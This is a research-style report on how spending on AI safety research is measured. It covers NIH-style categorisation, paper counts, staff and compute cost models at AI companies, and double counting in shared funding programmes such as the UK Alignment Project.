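Every year NIH tells Congress and the public how much it spends on particular diseases and research areas. Its older systems defined these categories in widely varying ways. In 2008, at Congress's request, NIH tried to make the figures more consistent by introducing a central system for counting them, the Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization system (RCDC). *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* explains that experts list terms and concepts for each category, and software matches the text of projects to those lists. All of NIH's institutes now use the same definition of each category.

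The new method changed the totals even though the spending had stayed the same. NIH warned readers to expect a "noticeable one-time adjustment" when they compared years. In a presentation, Hays (2008) promised fiscal 2007 figures under both the old and new methods, which is the right way to separate a change in method from a change in spending. Without those figures, the warning shows only that many totals were likely to move, not by how much or in which direction. It is evidence that the old tallies were inconsistent, but not that the institutes had exaggerated.

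An agency that began tagging AI safety research would face the same break in its figures, and could also publish one year's totals using both the old and new methods. Otherwise, readers might mistake the effect of a new keyword list for a sudden increase in concern about AI.

NIH holds the records of all its own projects and can impose one definition on all its institutes. Charities, companies and governments all pay for AI safety research, and no organisation holds all their project records or can impose one definition on them. Even central counting can leave a particular subject uncounted. NIH's *Reasons the Reported Funding Levels for Categories* says that the original 215 categories came from requests from Congress and public interest, and that they do not cover the agency's whole portfolio.

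Automation changes the incentive to over-label but probably does not remove it. An institute can no longer raise its total by labelling projects generously, but applicants who learn which terms the software uses can put them in their proposals. NIH makes the totals easier to check by publishing a list of every project counted in each category. *The Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization Process* describes more than 280 such categories. An AI safety funder could publish a similar list of its own grants without waiting for other funders to agree on a definition.

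## Can counts of papers show where the money went?

Counts of papers are a poor guide to spending on AI safety research. Published estimates of safety's share of AI papers range from 2% to 8.3%, and converting either figure into dollars requires an assumption about what a safety paper costs, which nobody seems to have measured. Papers are better evidence of who does the work. Most recent safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences have no visible link to the organisations that a spending tally would cover.

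### What a paper costs

People usually estimate safety spending from paper counts by multiplying safety's share of AI papers by total spending on AI research. The estimate is correct only if safety papers cost as much, on average, as other AI papers.

Suppose an agency spends $100 million on AI research and gets 1,000 papers, 80 of them about safety. If all papers cost the same, safety received $8 million. If a safety paper costs half as much as any other, safety received only $4.2 million, and if it costs twice as much, $14.8 million. In general, if p is safety's share of papers and c is the cost of a safety paper divided by the cost of any other paper:

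safety's share of the money = pc ÷ (pc + 1 − p)

The value of c could plausibly be above or below 1. Many safety papers cost far less than training a large model, but most other AI papers do not introduce a large model either. Some safety work, such as repeated testing of the most capable systems, also needs a lot of computing. The value can also change. If safety researchers moved from small models to large ones, their spending could rise while the number of papers stayed the same.

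### ETO's count

The largest count comes from ETO, which trained a classifier to apply its broad definition of AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its publications database, staff began with 2,806 articles that might concern safety, including papers from relevant conferences and workshops, and marked each one as safety research or not from its title and abstract. Colleagues using the same written definition independently marked 256 of these articles and agreed with the first reader on 75% of them.

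ETO then developed 83 rules for predicting the staff's answers. Most are based on particular words, publication venues or ranges of years, and the other 14 on which group of similar articles a paper belongs to. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision on the articles it used to develop them. It applied the rules to a larger collection, including 15,000 AI articles that staff had not marked, and trained the classifier on the resulting rough labels.

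In the final test, the classifier's precision was 73.1% and its recall was 79.8%. If those rates held for all AI research, ETO's total would be about 9% too high. They probably do not hold, because safety research was much more common in the test than it is in the literature. ETO's published scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety, and that the classifier wrongly marked about 13% of the rest as safety research. It marks only about 2% of all AI articles, so its false-positive rate across them must be below about 2%, presumably because most AI papers look nothing like safety research.

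As with tagged grants, even a small rate of false positives changes the result a lot. If the classifier wrongly marks 1% of other articles as safety research, safety's true share is about 1.3% rather than 2%. If it makes no such mistakes, the true share is about 2.5%, because the classifier also misses some safety research.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022. ETO's next count, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 for 2018–2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, with the annual number growing by 312% over the period. Some rules in the classifier used to identify safety articles depend on the year of publication, so it may treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety. This can help it sort individual articles, but it could also exaggerate growth.

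ETO's online almanac now covers 2019–2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and says they are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. For AI as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.8 million articles worldwide. Safety articles would then make up about 3% of all AI articles.

The rise from 2% to 3% is not reliable evidence of growth. In the previous edition, about 13,500 of the 45,000 safety articles (30%) had American authors. The new edition has fewer, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, a much bigger year for the subject. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations and a larger classification of research fields, so changes in method probably account for some of the difference. An analyst who wants a trend should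 take every year from the same edition.

### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

The 8.3% comes from a count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). An independent team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. There were four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explainability, and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers as safety research. The yearly count rose from 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place that year.

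Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers at ten conferences as part of a study of how AI research treats harm to Black communities. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. Of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025, 2,182 were about safety.

| Safety's share of papers | Up to 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
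| ETO, all English-language AI articles (from 2018) | about 2% | – | – | – |
| Three conferences (from 2019) | 0.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Ten conferences (from 2020) | 0.9% | 4.0% | 6.4% | – |

The 2% and the 8.3% differ mainly because they describe different years. ETO's figure is an average for 2018–2023, and most of the growth at the conferences came later. Up to 2023, safety's share at the conferences was less than half of ETO's. This is to be expected from the definitions, since ETO counts work on bias, explainability and the robustness of ordinary vision systems, which both conference counts mostly put in other categories.

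The choice of venues also affects the result, though it is harder to say how much. ETO's total covers all AI research, about a tenth of which applies AI to medicine. Much of that probably appears in medical journals, where papers on aligning language models are rare. The conferences attract people who build and study models, so safety research should make up a larger share of their papers than of AI papers in general.

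The two conference counts agree closely, but they are not independent. Both used DeepSeek models, relied on titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into almost the same four classes. Silva also checked the results by giving the same instructions to a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety research, and on 85% when judging whether ethics or safety was one of its main goals. The 85% is only moderately good, because most papers pass that second test and the models would have agreed on roughly 72% by chance.

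Changing the definition can change the total much more than changing the model. Silva compared the results with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had applied a broader definition to papers from many of the same conferences. Silva's first stage classified only 27.3% of their safety papers as safety research, with 31.0% under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics. Two people counting papers from the same proceedings could therefore get totals that differ by a factor of almost four.

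### From papers to dollars

The US civilian AI research budget shows how much these choices matter. NITRD puts the enacted budget for fiscal 2024 at $2,977.5 million.

| Share applied to the budget | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, all countries, 2018–2023 | 2% | $60m |
| Three conferences, 2024 | 4.2% | $125m |
| ETO, articles with American authors, 2019–2024 | 4.5% | $134m |
| Three conferences, 2026 | 8.3% | $247m |

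These amounts illustrate how sensitive the method is to its assumptions and are not estimates of federal spending. If a safety paper could cost anywhere from half to twice as much as other papers, the range widens from $60–247 million to about $30–456 million.

An American share seems a better match for an American budget than a worldwide one. In ETO's figures, the share is 4.5% for articles with American authors and 1.5% for those with Chinese authors, so using the worldwide 2% instead of the American share cuts the result by more than half. But the 4.5% also includes papers that companies and charities paid for. Applying it to federal money assumes that researchers with federal grants write about safety as often as researchers at Google or at a laboratory that Open Philanthropy supports. They probably write about it less often, at least on the narrow definition, because the charities choose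 grantees for their interest in the subject.

The budget also covers much more than the conferences do. NITRD records $1,188.5 million of it, or 40%, under headings other than AI, such as large-scale data and robotics. Excluding that money reduces the range to $36–148 million, but there is no good reason to think that none of it went to safety.

The Federation of American Scientists found that robustness, interpretability and fairness together received about 10% of the AI grant money from NSF's computing directorate between 2018 and 2022. ETO's definition of safety research covers roughly the same topics, but they made up only 2% of AI papers worldwide in nearly the same years, and 4.5% of American papers more recently. Safety papers may cost more than others, but a likelier explanation is that computer scientists with NSF grants work on these topics more often than other people who publish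 about AI. In either case, the worldwide share of papers would be a bad guide to how the directorate spent its money.

### Who the authors credit

Some papers contain more direct evidence, because authors often name their funders. The three-conference count also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, using a language model to check each match. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers. The next most credited charities were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

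Organisations on the list account for a shrinking share of safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the team could retrieve did, or 16%. The listed organisations are producing more papers than before, but researchers elsewhere account for most of the growth.

This supports the view that a tally of safety funders misses much of the work. Someone paid for the other 804 papers, possibly through general research grants, but the figures do not show how many of the papers those grants supported. The money could also have come from companies, universities' own budgets or foreign governments. The team searched only for names on its list, so its results do not distinguish a paper that credited an ordinary NSF grant from one that credited nobody.

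The 16% is a lower bound, because the team checked only affiliations on the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements. The team estimated that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the share to only about 17%, so which names are on the list probably matters more. But some of the 150 papers are linked to a safety organisation only through an author's job or fellowship, and another funder may have paid for the research.

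The number of credits is also a poor guide to the size of the grants. Suppose a paper acknowledges a $20,000 travel and computing award from a charity and a $600,000 grant from a government agency. Each funder gets one credit, and giving each half a credit instead would be just as misleading.

Open Philanthropy's own grants show how poorly counts of papers can track spending. Its technical safety grants came to $46 million in 2024 alone, or about $380,000 for each of the 120 papers, even though those papers span eight years and many probably had other funders too. Much of the money must have gone to work that grantees had not yet published or would never present at these conferences, or to papers whose authors did not credit Open Philanthropy.

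### How complete are acknowledgements?

The best evidence on whether counts of papers can show where money went comes from cancer research. In *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016) read 7,510 cancer papers from 2011 with at least one British author. Authors named at least one funder in 52.1% of them. Those papers listed 3.3 funders on average, and 64% listed at least two.

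Grassano and colleagues then emailed a sample of authors who had named no funder. Most who replied said that their employer had supported the work or that it had needed no funding. From these answers, the researchers estimated that authors had left out all their outside funding in fewer than 3% of the papers. But only 77 people replied, and they may have been more careful than those who did not.

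Earlier studies that started with papers known to have a particular kind of funding found far more omissions. Grassano and colleagues list three such studies, in which authors disclosed the funding in 73% of papers from a European biotechnology programme, 75% from Australian medical research and 53% from Dutch climate research. Some of the difference may arise because researchers report papers to a funder even when its grant supported only part of the work. Even so, a 3% omission rate looks too optimistic for AI.

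The same review cites a study of 335,000 computer science documents from 1990 to 2004, of which 56.1% acknowledged funding. At that rate, about 420 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 would name no funder. Habits may have changed since then, but the study shows why a missing acknowledgement should not count as evidence of a general grant.

Money from authors' own employers is especially easy to miss. *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) warns that acknowledgements tend to concentrate on outside funders and ignore support from authors' institutions. A professor on a university salary who writes a safety paper without a grant will usually acknowledge no funder, and a company researcher has little reason to acknowledge the company. Acknowledgement habits also vary by country, which would distort an international comparison. According to *Funding acknowledgment analysis*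 (2016), authors acknowledged grant funding in about 70% of Chinese papers from 2009, compared with 43% of all papers in the Web of Science, a large database of publications.

Analysts can use the funder lists in databases such as Web of Science instead of reading thousands of acknowledgements, but these lists contain errors too. Grassano and colleagues found that Web of Science detected funding information in 93% of the cancer papers that named a funder, but its number of funders differed from their own count from reading the papers in 32% of cases. In one paper, the authors stated that the study had no funding but declared other money their organisations had received, and the database recorded all those organisations as funders of the study.

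### Research that appears late or nowhere

Papers follow funding with a delay, and the estimate depends on how long that delay is. If research takes two years to publish, the papers from 2026 reflect money spent in 2024, and 8.3% is the right conference share to apply to the 2024 budget. If there is no delay, the right share is 4.2%. Assuming a two-year delay instead of none nearly doubles the estimate, from $125 million to $247 million. The delay also means that papers provide almost no evidence yet about the large increase in charitable funding since 2024.

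Databases add a further, shorter delay. ETO warns that its data for recent years are incomplete because its sources take time to add new articles. If those sources add journal articles more slowly than conference papers, safety's measured share of a year's papers could change after the year ends, as the missing articles are added.

Some safety research is missing from these counts. In *AI safety*, an early attempt to measure the field from publications, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) noted that much of the interesting work appeared only as unreviewed preprints or as blog posts and the comments beneath them. For security reasons, some organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided not to publish most of their research. Conference counts also leave out workshop papers and reports that research organisations put on their own websites.

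This probably affects the narrow field more than the broad one. Silva found only 28 papers in six years, 1.3% of the safety papers, whose main topic was keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva concludes that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. The finding is accurate for the main programmes of these ten conferences, but it is weak evidence about the whole field because the study excluded the places where much of this work appears. A laboratory with as much funding as Redwood Research could publish a year's work in online reports without adding to the count.

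The early study by Juric and colleagues also shows how a keyword search can find the wrong papers. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of results seemed relevant. Yet the journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included forecasting, decision trees and fuzzy systems. Many of these papers were probably ordinary research on easily interpreted models. They may fit the broad definition, but few people worried about advanced AI would consider them part of their field.

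### When the papers change their name

A rising share of safety papers could partly reflect a change in how authors describe their work. As safety became more prominent, people working on the general reliability of models had more reason to present their results as safety research, a practice some researchers call "safetywashing". Silva put general reliability work in a separate class partly to keep such papers out of the total, but did not measure how common they are.

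One of Silva's results suggests that relabelling does not fully explain the rise in safety papers. If authors had only added a sentence about safety to ordinary papers, more of the papers that passed the first stage should have failed the second, which asked whether safety was one of the main goals. Instead, the numbers of papers passing each stage rose together. But the second stage also relied on the abstract, so an author who rewrote the whole abstract around safety would have passed both.

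The classification itself can have a similar effect, even if authors describe their work honestly. Under Silva's rules, research on attacks that fool an AI system counts as reliability work if the system is a narrow vision model, but as safety research if it is a language model. A professor who spent 2020 fooling image classifiers and 2025 fooling chatbots would be reclassified as a safety researcher, perhaps with the same students and the same general grant. Many people made a similar switch after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Part of the rise in safety's share may therefore come from existing research groups changing the systems they study, without any new money for safety. The team behind the three-conference count has published its full list of papers, so anyone could test this by checking what the same authors were working on in 2020.

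## How is safety spending inside AI companies estimated?

AI companies fund their own safety research from revenue and investors' money, so there are no grants to add up, and much of the work never becomes a paper. Analysts usually count safety staff and estimate what they cost instead. The latest count, from March 2026, suggests that four leading developers spend roughly $150–370 million a year on safety staff. Including computing could easily double that.

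No large developer seems to publish a safety budget. The Future of Life Institute grades companies for its *AI Safety Index* largely from public documents and a survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), only five of the nine companies completed the survey, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. A survey about safety spending would probably not get a better response.

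Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose much more about their finances. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. That figure does not separate safety experiments from ordinary training or from running the Claude chatbot for customers.

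Any figure a company did publish would need careful reading. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that investors would see a normal company. With job applicants or regulators, Anthropic would have reason to make its safety spending look large.

### Staff multiplied by cost

The independent analyst who compiled the $111.2 million tally for 2024 had earlier built a simple model of four companies, using staff figures from about 2023:

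annual safety spending = safety staff × median salary × 2

The analyst doubles salaries to cover the other costs of employing someone. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30% to a salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. Of two non-profit safety laboratories, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent 1.6 times its wage bill in total and Redwood Research spent 3.3 times, so the analyst chose 2 as a rule of thumb.

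| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32m |
| Conjecture, a small start-up | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5m |
| All four | | | | $32m (range $19–54m) |

Multiplying the middle of each staff range by the cost per person gives a total of $30.5 million, close to the model's $32 million. Anthropic's cost per person is lower than the rule gives (twice $360,000, or $720,000), but correcting it would add only about $3 million.

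The range for the total is too narrow. The lowest figures for each company add up to $12 million and the highest to $73 million. The model's range is smaller because, in the model, guesses that are too high for some companies often offset guesses that are too low for others. But an analyst who misses some of the safety staff at one company will probably miss some at the others too.

### Bringing the estimate up to date

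The $32 million estimate is now largely out of date. In 2025 the same analyst listed 40 full-time technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 10 at Conjecture. At the old cost per person, these 95 people would cost $48 million a year. The analyst worked partly from the companies' published research and included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. Some readers thought the numbers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40.

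An estimate from the following year is much higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

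| Staff count | Cost per person | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 95 people, 2025 | $300,000–600,000, as in the old model | $48m |
| 373 people, 2026 | $400,000 | $149m |
| 373 people, 2026 | $600,000 | $224m |
| 373 people, 2026 | $1 million | $373m |

The $600,000 row assumes that everyone Olson counted does safety research, that the old model's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic applies to all four companies, and that pay has not risen since about 2023. The last assumption is probably wrong because companies compete hard for AI researchers, so the table also includes a row for $1 million, which is an illustrative figure rather than a measured average.

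Hiring cannot explain most of the difference between the two counts, because OpenAI would have had to go from 15 safety staff to 200 within months. More likely, Olson counted many people whom the analyst left out, such as those who test products or work on safeguards against misuse. Mentat points out that the count comes with no definition of safety, so comparing it with the 2025 figure would not show how fast spending grew.

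The 3.4% is also a share of the whole workforce, which includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. The share of research staff who work on safety must be higher, unless nearly everyone at these companies does research. The 3.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how close the companies are to the proposed target of spending a third of their R&D budgets on safety.

### The cost of computing

Doubling salaries to estimate safety spending may have been reasonable for a non-profit laboratory, but it leaves out most of the computing that a large developer can give its safety researchers. The analyst called the estimate conservative for this reason.

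Estimates that leave out computing could miss a large amount of safety spending. Anthropic's accounts show that it spends $17.9 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, at the rate of the first half of 2026. If 1% of that went to safety research, it would come to $179 million. The 170 or so safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together would cost about $102 million at $600,000 each. An error of one percentage point in the share of Anthropic's computing assigned to safety could therefore change an estimate more than leaving out all of those staff.

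An analyst could avoid this problem by measuring safety's share of computing directly. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to finding ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that share. About six people familiar with its work said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The company disbanded the team, then about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

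Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the team got much less than 20%. It is harder to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short, because one source said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%.

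The wording allowed very different amounts. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, the promise could have meant 2,000 chips in each of the four years, or 500 chips a year, reaching 20% only over the whole period. Kahn's source thought it could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. On that reading, a team that received 1–2% in its first year would have been on schedule, though OpenAI disbanded it before the rest of the schedule could apply.

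The phrase "secured to date" also limited the pledge to a share of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's 10,000 chips had grown to 100,000 by the fourth year, the most generous of these readings would have given the team 2,000 chips, or 2% of the total. A percentage of computing means little unless the company also states the total it applies to and the period it covers.

OpenAI could have published the actual figure. According to Kahn, it set computing budgets every quarter, so it must have known roughly how much each team received. But a safety team's allocation may leave out some of a company's spending on safety. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development. Some of the computing for those tests may come from other teams' budgets, so a company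 could disband its safety team and still spend, or claim to spend, more on safety.

### What companies publish

Two studies have used research papers to find out what kind of safety work companies do. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They kept papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, a criterion close to the narrow definition.

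This left 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues put each one into the category that fitted best:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Seven other topics | 11 | 14% |

Two of the seven other topics had no papers: how to limit the harm from a model that its developer does not trust, and the risks that arise when AI systems interact. The study counted only the companies' safety papers, so it shows how their published safety work was divided but not what share of their research was on safety.

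In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI companies' research papers that concern safety, using a broader definition that includes bias, privacy and problems with products already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by people at five companies and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from the companies. They divided credit for shared papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

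The company figure mainly describes Google DeepMind, which wrote about 63% of the companies' generative AI papers after the adjustment. Microsoft wrote 24%, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about 4% each. These shares depend partly on where Strauss and colleagues looked for papers. Their main database had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's papers, and some of OpenAI's, from the companies' websites. They did not do this for Meta, and warn that its output is probably larger than they counted.

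The 16% could be too high or too low because companies don't publish all their research. A company might run 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, so the true share is 10%. If it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others, it produces 5 safety papers and 9 others, and safety appears to be 36% of its research. If it publishes a tenth of the safety projects and half of the others, safety appears to be 2%.

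Companies have reasons to withhold some safety research. Delaney and colleagues mention that publishing a safety technique can help people who want to defeat it, and that a method that also improves performance may be too valuable to share with competitors. Publishing interpretability work carries relatively little risk, while some work on defending models against attack is safer kept private. The 24% for interpretability and 13% for robustness may therefore reflect what companies are willing to publish as much as how they divide their effort.

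Competition probably discourages companies from publishing ordinary AI research more than safety research, which would make the 16% too high. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If it mostly holds back work on making models more capable, safety's share of its papers will rise even if it does no additional safety research.

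### Research that also improves the product

Even with complete company accounts, researchers would have to decide which work counts as safety research. Human feedback, the largest category in the Delaney study, is a difficult case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers people prefer, was developed as a safety technique, but it also makes a model much better at doing what customers ask. Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. Leaving out the human feedback papers would reduce their total from 80 papers to 49.

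The OECD's rule for government budgets, which classifies research by the funder's main objective, is little help with AI companies because a company can fund a project for both safety and product development. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, asking Anthropic why it paid for a project would not show which category the spending belongs in.

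Another possible rule is to count only work that a company would not do for commercial reasons. Delaney and colleagues considered how far reputation, regulation and usefulness encourage companies to study each topic. They picked out three on which companies had published little and which they seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to study: risks from interacting AI systems, building deliberately misaligned models to study, and designing systems that are safe from the start. These topics account for 3 of the 80 papers, partly because having few papers was one of the criteria for choosing them. The rule may be useful to a charity deciding what to fund, but using it to measure spending requires guessing what each company would have done for commercial reasons alone.

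Staff counts have the same difficulty. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Security can include preventing the theft of a dangerous model, which many people worried about catastrophe would count as safety work. Reliability can mean just keeping a service online, and ETO's definition excludes most privacy research. At $600,000 each, these engineers would cost $90 million a year, so counting all of them would raise the $224 million estimate by 40%.

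## Who pays when the research crosses borders?

Most cross-border safety research seems to have no budget of its own. Each group pays for salaries, travel and computing with money it already has at home, so there may be no record of what the collaboration cost. Sometimes governments, companies and charities pay into a shared programme instead. These programmes are much easier to find, but several partners tend to announce the same money. The British-led Alignment Project, for example, has awarded about £27 million, and adding two of its partners' announcements to that figure would overstate the total by almost a quarter.

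### A joint project without a joint budget

Suppose a British and an American university spend two years studying how to detect deception by AI systems. The costs might look like this:

| Cost | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher in Britain | £160,000 | British grant for machine learning |
| Doctoral student in the United States | £120,000 | American grant for computer science |
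| Both professors' time | £70,000 | The two universities |
| Computing | £40,000 | The American university |
| Travel between the two groups | £10,000 | British grant for machine learning |
| Total | £400,000 | |

Travel is the only cost due to the border, and it makes up 2.5% of the total. An analyst searching for money labelled as international cooperation would find £10,000 at most, and probably nothing, because the travel money is part of an ordinary grant.

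Tagging could find more, but each grant's abstract describes only half of the project. If the British abstract mentions deception and the American one mentions only "evaluation of language models", a tag might find the British £170,000 and miss the American £120,000. Even a perfect tag would miss the other £110,000, which comes from the universities' general budgets. There is little risk of double counting, since each side pays for different things.

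### What the Alignment Project pays for

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on the alignment and control of AI systems. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project began with more than £15 million. Its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Schmidt Sciences. Those that joined in February 2026 included OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government institute. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in additional money, for a total of £27 million.

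The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects. The successful applicants came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average award would be £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects.

A grant from the Alignment Project can cover most of the costs in the example above. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists salaries, travel, access to computing and a share of office costs as eligible, but excludes lobbying and staff training. Applicants can also use money from other funders if they declare it, so an award may not show the full cost of the research.

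It is much harder to find out how much each partner paid:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | up to $1m, or about £0.5m if these are Canadian dollars |
| AWS | up to £5m in computing credits, which may be on top of the £27m |
| All other partners | no individual amounts announced |

The other partners include three British public bodies: the AI Security Institute, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Without the contributions from OpenAI and Canada, the £27 million total falls to about £20.9 million, the most that British public bodies could have contributed. If the total includes £5 million of AWS credits, that maximum falls to £15.9 million. It falls further if Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences or any other private partner contributed to the total.

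The computing credits are also hard to value. AWS presumably counts them at the price customers would pay, but providing the computing may cost it much less. The customer price is the better measure of what the credits are worth to a researcher who would otherwise have bought the same computing. To estimate what AWS gave up, an analyst would need the company's own cost, which outsiders would have to guess.

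Universities and non-profits receive grants, but companies may instead receive venture capital, which is money invested in exchange for a stake in the business. A start-up can spend that money on sales as well as research. If any of the £27 million is venture capital, only the part that companies spend on research should count.

### When the £27 million reaches researchers

Official descriptions of the £27 million differ slightly. In February 2026 the UK government said the money was "available". In March a minister told Parliament that the project was distributing "up to £27m" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described more than £27 million as awarded. None of these statements means that researchers had already received the money.

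The institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. It recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, and that projects in the programme generally last six to 24 months. If all 60 projects had started in March 2026, about £11 million of the £27 million would fall in 2026 if they lasted two years, and all of it if they lasted six months.

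The £27 million is not an annual budget either. In February the government expected to open a second round in the summer, but according to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to run other academic grant programmes.

### How one award enters several totals

The Canadian part of the Alignment Project shows how the same award can appear in more than one country's announcements. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute up to $1 million through CIFAR for research in Canada. The four projects that Brooks announced receive this money for one year, with a possible second. CIFAR describes them as part of both its own research programme for the Canadian institute and the Alignment Project.

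In this case Canadian public money goes to researchers at Canadian universities, and none of it needs to leave the country. If the £27 million includes this money, describing the full amount as British spending credits Britain with what Canada spent at home. After the first year's $660,000, the commitment has $340,000 left, which would pay for a second year of only two of the four projects at the same rate.

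OpenAI's contribution overlaps with the British figure in the same way. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant, which it converts to about £5.6 million. The company says the money allows the project to fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already assessed, rather than creating a new programme. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant, so the money could also appear in its accounts.

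Adding OpenAI's £5.6 million and Canada's £0.5 million to the project's £27 million total gives £33.1 million, which is about 23% too high if the total already includes both contributions. Counting Schmidt Sciences as a separate funder could make the error larger, because it is also a partner in the project and runs other AI safety grants.

For a single award, the error can be larger. Suppose a university in Toronto receives £400,000 through a shared programme. The British government pays £150,000 of this, a Canadian agency £100,000 and an American company £150,000. The university then passes £80,000 to a collaborator in Edinburgh.

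| Method of counting | Britain | Canada | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up announcements | £400,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 | £650,000 |
| By who pays | £150,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 | £400,000 |
| By who does the research | £80,000 | £320,000 | £0 | £400,000 |

The British figure in the top row is £400,000 because the British-led programme announces the whole award. The other two rows both give the correct total but make Britain's part look very different.

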